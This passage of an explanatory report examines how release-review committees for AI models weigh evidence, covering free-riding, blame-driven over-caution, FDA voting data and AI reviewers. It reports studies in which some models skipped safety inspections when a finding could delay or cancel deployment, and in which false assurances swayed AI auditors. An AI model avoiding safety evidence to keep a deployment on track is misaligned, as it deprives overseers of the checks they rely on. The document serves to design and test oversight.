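Li calls any such rule "conservative", whichever option the group favours. Here, a conservative review is one with a low clearance line. The two uses agree at the 99% prior but conflict at 80%, where Li's conservative group would clear more models. If that group lowered the bar to 0.60, for example, it would clear models with up to about an 8% chance of being unsafe, which a regulator would find hard to defend as a way of motivating staff.

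The model also leaves out reviews that end without a verdict, so its formula shouldn't replace the 1% and 80% lines. But free-riding can just as easily weaken a review that uses those lines.

### Members who want different verdicts

So far the reviewers have agreed about the costs. If they disagree and each holds private evidence, they have a reason to distort their reports, like the reviewer who believed 0.5% but said 2.5%. Colleagues who expect this will discount the report, which tempts the reviewer to exaggerate more. Reviewers then can't give exact figures that their colleagues would believe, so the reports become cruder and may amount to little more than "pass" or "fail". The committee loses more information as the disagreement widens.

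A mixed committee can still do better than any of its members deciding alone, as long as their attitudes aren't too far apart. Letting members abstain when their own evidence is weak also helps, because otherwise they have to cast a vote that gives the others almost no information.

Disagreement has an advantage, however, if nobody can hide evidence. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, studied committees whose members choose how much evidence to gather and everyone sees every result. Members gather evidence partly to prevent mistakes and partly to change one another's minds. They have the second motive only when they disagree, and for a given voting rule, a more polarised committee gathers more evidence in total.

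Zhao finds that if someone can choose both the members and the voting rule, the best committee requires a unanimous vote to overturn the status quo. One member of this committee leans moderately towards the status quo, and the rest strongly oppose it. The opponents will nearly always vote for change, so the moderate member effectively decides alone, and the others have to find evidence that would persuade that member.

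The hardest-working investigators are likely to be those who dislike the verdict the review would reach if testing stopped today. Suppose the status quo is a hold, the model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and the moderate member will clear it at 1% or below. Investigators who badly want a release need two clean audits of the kind used earlier. Those who oppose release already have the result they want, and further audits might change it. If the chance started at 0.5%, the model would be on course for clearance, so its opponents would have the stronger reason to search for problems.

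A release review should use this result carefully, because Zhao assumes in the main model that members see all the evidence. A product manager who wants a release may work hard to get one but could also leave out a bad transcript. Partisan investigators are therefore suitable only if software records every test and the whole panel can read the results.

The person who appoints the committee should also usually choose a decider with a somewhat different attitude from their own. For example, a developer that wanted a 1% clearance line might appoint someone with a line of 0.5%, so that investigators would need three clean audits instead of two. This has much the same effect as Li's higher bar. But an extreme decider discourages everyone from gathering evidence, because it can't change the decider's mind.

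The best mix of reviewers also depends on how hard the evidence is to obtain. Zhao cites work by Beniers and Swank on advisory committees, which found that like-minded members work best when information is easy to obtain and mixed members work best when it is hard to obtain. A panel that reads finished test reports may therefore need less disagreement than a team that has to invent new attacks.

### Blame for approving a failure

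In 1997 an American regulator approved Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure that was later linked to more than 140 deaths.

 

*Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2013) recounts how newspapers then singled out the advisory committee members who had voted for the drug, but not those who had voted against it. Nobody faces similar blame for rejecting a good drug, because people learn how a drug performs in general use only if the regulator approves it.

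Even a little blame of this kind can distort a large committee. Suppose all the reviewers read the same reassuring test reports, which are wrong for 1% of models. Each reviewer has a 10% chance of misreading them, and a simple majority decides whether to clear or block the model. Clearing it has an expected loss of 10, compared with 49.5 for blocking it, so a reviewer who has read the reports correctly should want to clear it.

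That reviewer's vote changes the verdict only if the others split evenly. But if the committee clears the model, everyone who voted to pass it has a 1% chance of being blamed, however large the majority. The table shows how much personal blame, in the same units, is enough to make the reviewer vote to fail the model, assuming the others vote honestly.

| Reviewers | Chance that this vote decides | Blame needed to deter a pass |
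|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3,950 |
| 5 | 4.9% | about 190 |
| 15 | 0.016% | 0.65 |
| 25 | 0.00008% | 0.003 |

A sole reviewer would block this model only if they feared blame four times as bad as a false clearance. In a committee of 25, even the slightest blame would be enough. As more members vote defensively, close votes become more likely and each vote matters more, so adding a few members doesn't always make a committee more cautious. But Midjord and colleagues prove that, in their voting model, a very large committee rejects almost everything under any majority rule, however small the blame.

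They also looked at votes from 174 meetings of 21 FDA advisory committees, with 3 to 26 members taking part. Each additional member was associated with a 1.3% lower likelihood that any given member would vote for approval, or about 30% between the smallest and largest committees. This is only a simple correlation. The FDA often invites extra specialists, and it may do so more often for drugs that raise difficult questions.

 

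Discussion before the vote is a partial remedy, but in this model it works only if approval must be unanimous. Under majority rule, a member can overstate the evidence so that colleagues approve the drug, then vote against it to avoid blame. Under unanimity, everyone who wants approval must vote for it and share the risk, so members have no reason to mislead one another. This is a better reason to require unanimity than wanting to be strict, but a unanimous committee still has the weaknesses described earlier if its members don't talk first.

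A release review could also reduce the imbalance directly by publishing the reviewers' probabilities without their names and having one named person make the decision. Blind tests with planted safe models would also help, because they reveal wrong blocks that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Will an AI reviewer look for evidence?

AI models can read far more transcripts than people can, and they have no career to protect. Developers already use them in audits, including the saboteur audit described earlier. Several papers from 2026 suggest that AI reviewers have their own problems, but most of this work is small in scale, and none of it measures how well AI models make real release decisions.

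Tafveez's *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) introduces a benchmark called SAFE, which puts a model in charge of deploying a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The model can inspect safety evidence first or deploy at once. The benchmark's 900 written scenarios vary the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspecting, and how the evidence is made available. Tafveez ran each scenario five times on four models.

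When a safety report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3, an older OpenAI model, in 48%. The severity of the possible harm had a large effect. For o3, the rate rose from 15% when the harm was negligible to 89% when it was high.

The probability of a problem affected the models' decisions to inspect much less than it should have. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150 and a cancellation earned nothing. If every problem caused a failure, inspecting would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem was 10%, and 105 points when it was 70%. Inspecting deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, so a reviewer maximizing points would inspect only at the two smallest deductions in the first case and at all four in the second. Yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the models' inspection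 rates by at most 21 percentage points.

In a further test on 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when inspection was free and created no further duties. When it cost 60 points, Opus inspected 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet about a third of the time, and o3 18%. When inspection was free but a finding might delay or cancel the deployment, o3 inspected only 40% of the time and Sonnet 90%, while Opus and GPT-5.5 still always inspected. Tafveez includes some of these scenarios because the models had reacted strongly to small changes in them, so the rates may not apply more widely.

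A developer can avoid much of this problem by giving an AI reviewer all the evidence automatically and keeping the launch schedule out of its instructions. The developer should separately test how the reviewer responds to the evidence. Opus inspected most often in SAFE but was the least likely to halt a deployment afterwards, doing so in 53% of inspected cases, compared with 74% for Sonnet.

### Assurances sway verdicts more than alarms

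An AI reviewer may read all the material it is given and still trust false claims in it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models C and C++ code to check for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis tool. Some of the notes falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The study ran 16,572 audits, using 11 model configurations and 916 pairs of functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one.

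One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the vulnerable functions when the notes were true but only 64% when they gave false assurances. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the alarm made it look for the check, which it then found. In a follow-up with seven other models, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by 16 percentage points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24 points).

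A developer's safety case consists largely of assurances, so this weakness could matter a great deal in a release review. The largest drop in detection that Liu and Gao found was 19 percentage points. If misleading notes caused the same drop in the worked example's audit, from 70% to 51%, a clean result would lower p from 5% to only 2.8%, instead of 1.7%.

Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed on new code. It worked better to check each note in a separate step and then show the model which ones were wrong. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance. The study has only two authors, though its samples are fairly large. It covers isolated functions whose notes a model can check against the code, and many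 claims in a safety case are harder to check.

### Similar models miss the same faults

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that adding AI reviewers does little to correct one reviewer's mistakes if the reviewers share a model family, tools or safeguards. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families counted as about two independent votes. The correction used earlier for similar prompts also applies to similar reviewers. It implies a correlation of about 0.44 between these judges, and at that correlation, doubling the panel to 18 would raise the equivalent number of independent votes only from 2.0 to 2.1.

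They also calculate that a second AI reviewer would catch about 10% of the faults the first system missed if both use the same model family, 51% if the second uses a different developer's model and tools, and 86% if it combines several developers' models with fixed checks that don't rely on AI. In the same calculation, an internal team with this combined reviewer does much better than an outside firm that uses the developer's own model family.

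These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, so they are not measurements. The correlation comes from judges that scored written answers, and audits might give a different figure. The ordering is still plausible, because a shared blind spot raised the loss so much in the five-reviewer example.

### A panel that never abstained

Even a varied panel may be unwilling to answer "don't know". In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI models referee 378 player actions from nine runs of a crisis exercise. The referee set each action's difficulty, and a fixed die roll then decided whether the action succeeded. A panel of four models from different developers (Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) produced one set of rulings.

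Panel members could answer "not sure", which the study defined as a confidence below 0.4, but none did in 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence was 0.56 and the average was 0.76. Disagreement within the panel was no better as a warning, since the panel's rulings changed the rulebook's outcome in 9.1% of cases where its members agreed most and 10.5% where they disagreed most.

Epstein also ran two of the models again on the same actions. They changed 14% to 16% of their outcomes when they could set the difficulty freely, but 3% to 6% when they started from the rulebook's figure and could only adjust it. A developer that uses AI reviewers should therefore give them a fixed scoring rule to start from and run each review more than once.

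This single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it tests an exercise from the author's own organisation. The actions had no correct rulings, so nobody can tell which answers should have been "not sure". But the result is a good reason not to rely on AI reviewers to say when they are unsure. The committee can instead ask them for a probability and apply its own two thresholds, provided it has tested their probabilities on models whose true state it knows.

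### Assigning the roles

The research suggests separating the people who search for evidence from those who judge it. The table shows one way to do this in a release review. The arrangement is a judgement based on the work above, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Role | Task | Suitable people |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-case team | Show that the model is safe enough to release | Developer's staff who want the release |
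| Attack team | Find faults and ways around the safeguards | People who gain credit for finding problems |
| Estimators | Read all the evidence and give probabilities | About five people with good records in blind tests |
| Independent reviewer | Repeat key tests with different tools, with power to force a hold | Someone outside the developer's control |
| Decider | Apply the lines and sign the verdict | A named person of moderate caution |

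The body that sets the loss table stays outside this group. Both search teams should have a budget and a list of risks, with one person responsible for each risk to reduce free-riding. Their tools should save every result automatically to a file that all the reviewers can read.

Strong attitudes are useful in the search teams but not in the decider. An organiser can ask candidates how many clean audits they would need before clearing a model that starts at a probability of 5%. Someone who would clear it with no audits has a line of at least 5%. Someone who wants the probability below 0.01% would need six clean audits in a row, and investigators might reasonably give up. The official lines require two, so a decider who asks for two or three would keep the teams working without making their task hopeless.

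The estimators should write down their probabilities before they discuss them, then share their evidence and revise. Keeping the group small limits free-riding and defensive voting. AI reviewers can help by reading transcripts and checking individual claims in the safety case, but they should check each claim separately before they see the developer's conclusion. A person should still read the most alarming transcripts, as in the saboteur audit.

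### Checking independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get a 0 if it ran the developer's own model on the developer's unverified reports. If a company won't disclose which model an AI auditor uses, the grade for shared technology can't exceed 1.

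The minimum grades for different levels of risk are provisional, and a grade of 2 in one respect may not be worth the same as a 2 in another. The three questions are still a useful checklist. A developer could publish the answers for each reviewer instead of calling the whole panel independent. Under the protocol, an AI system may gather evidence, but a named person with authority to withhold the final opinion must sign it.

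### Noticing a panel that is too lax or too timid

Planted models are a clearer guide to a panel's standards than the share of models it clears, because that share can also change when the models become safer or more dangerous. The share can also barely move when many individual outcomes change. Epstein's panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8.

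The five-reviewer committee that clears a model on four passes should fail to clear about 8% of safe models and should clear about 0.7% of unsafe ones. If it failed to clear three out of ten planted safe models, the organisers should suspect that it has become too timid, because a result that bad would have only about a 4% chance of happening by luck. Even one clearance among ten planted unsafe models deserves an investigation, because the chance of that happening by luck is less than 7%.

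Organisers can look for other signs in the ordinary records.

| Record | Sign of a lax panel | Sign of a timid panel |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before a verdict | Clears with fewer clean results than the lines require | Asks for more tests after p is well below the clearance line |
| Probabilities | Fall as the release date approaches, without new evidence | Rise when reviewers learn that their names will be public |
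| Objections | Disappear after a private conversation with management | Recur without anyone proposing a test to settle them |

The right response depends on what has changed. If the panel's probabilities no longer match the results of blind tests, its members need feedback or replacement. If the probabilities are accurate but the verdicts don't follow from them, the decider is using their own loss table and should return to the official one. If reviewers have stopped looking, the organisers should give them more time or clearer responsibilities before changing the decision thresholds.
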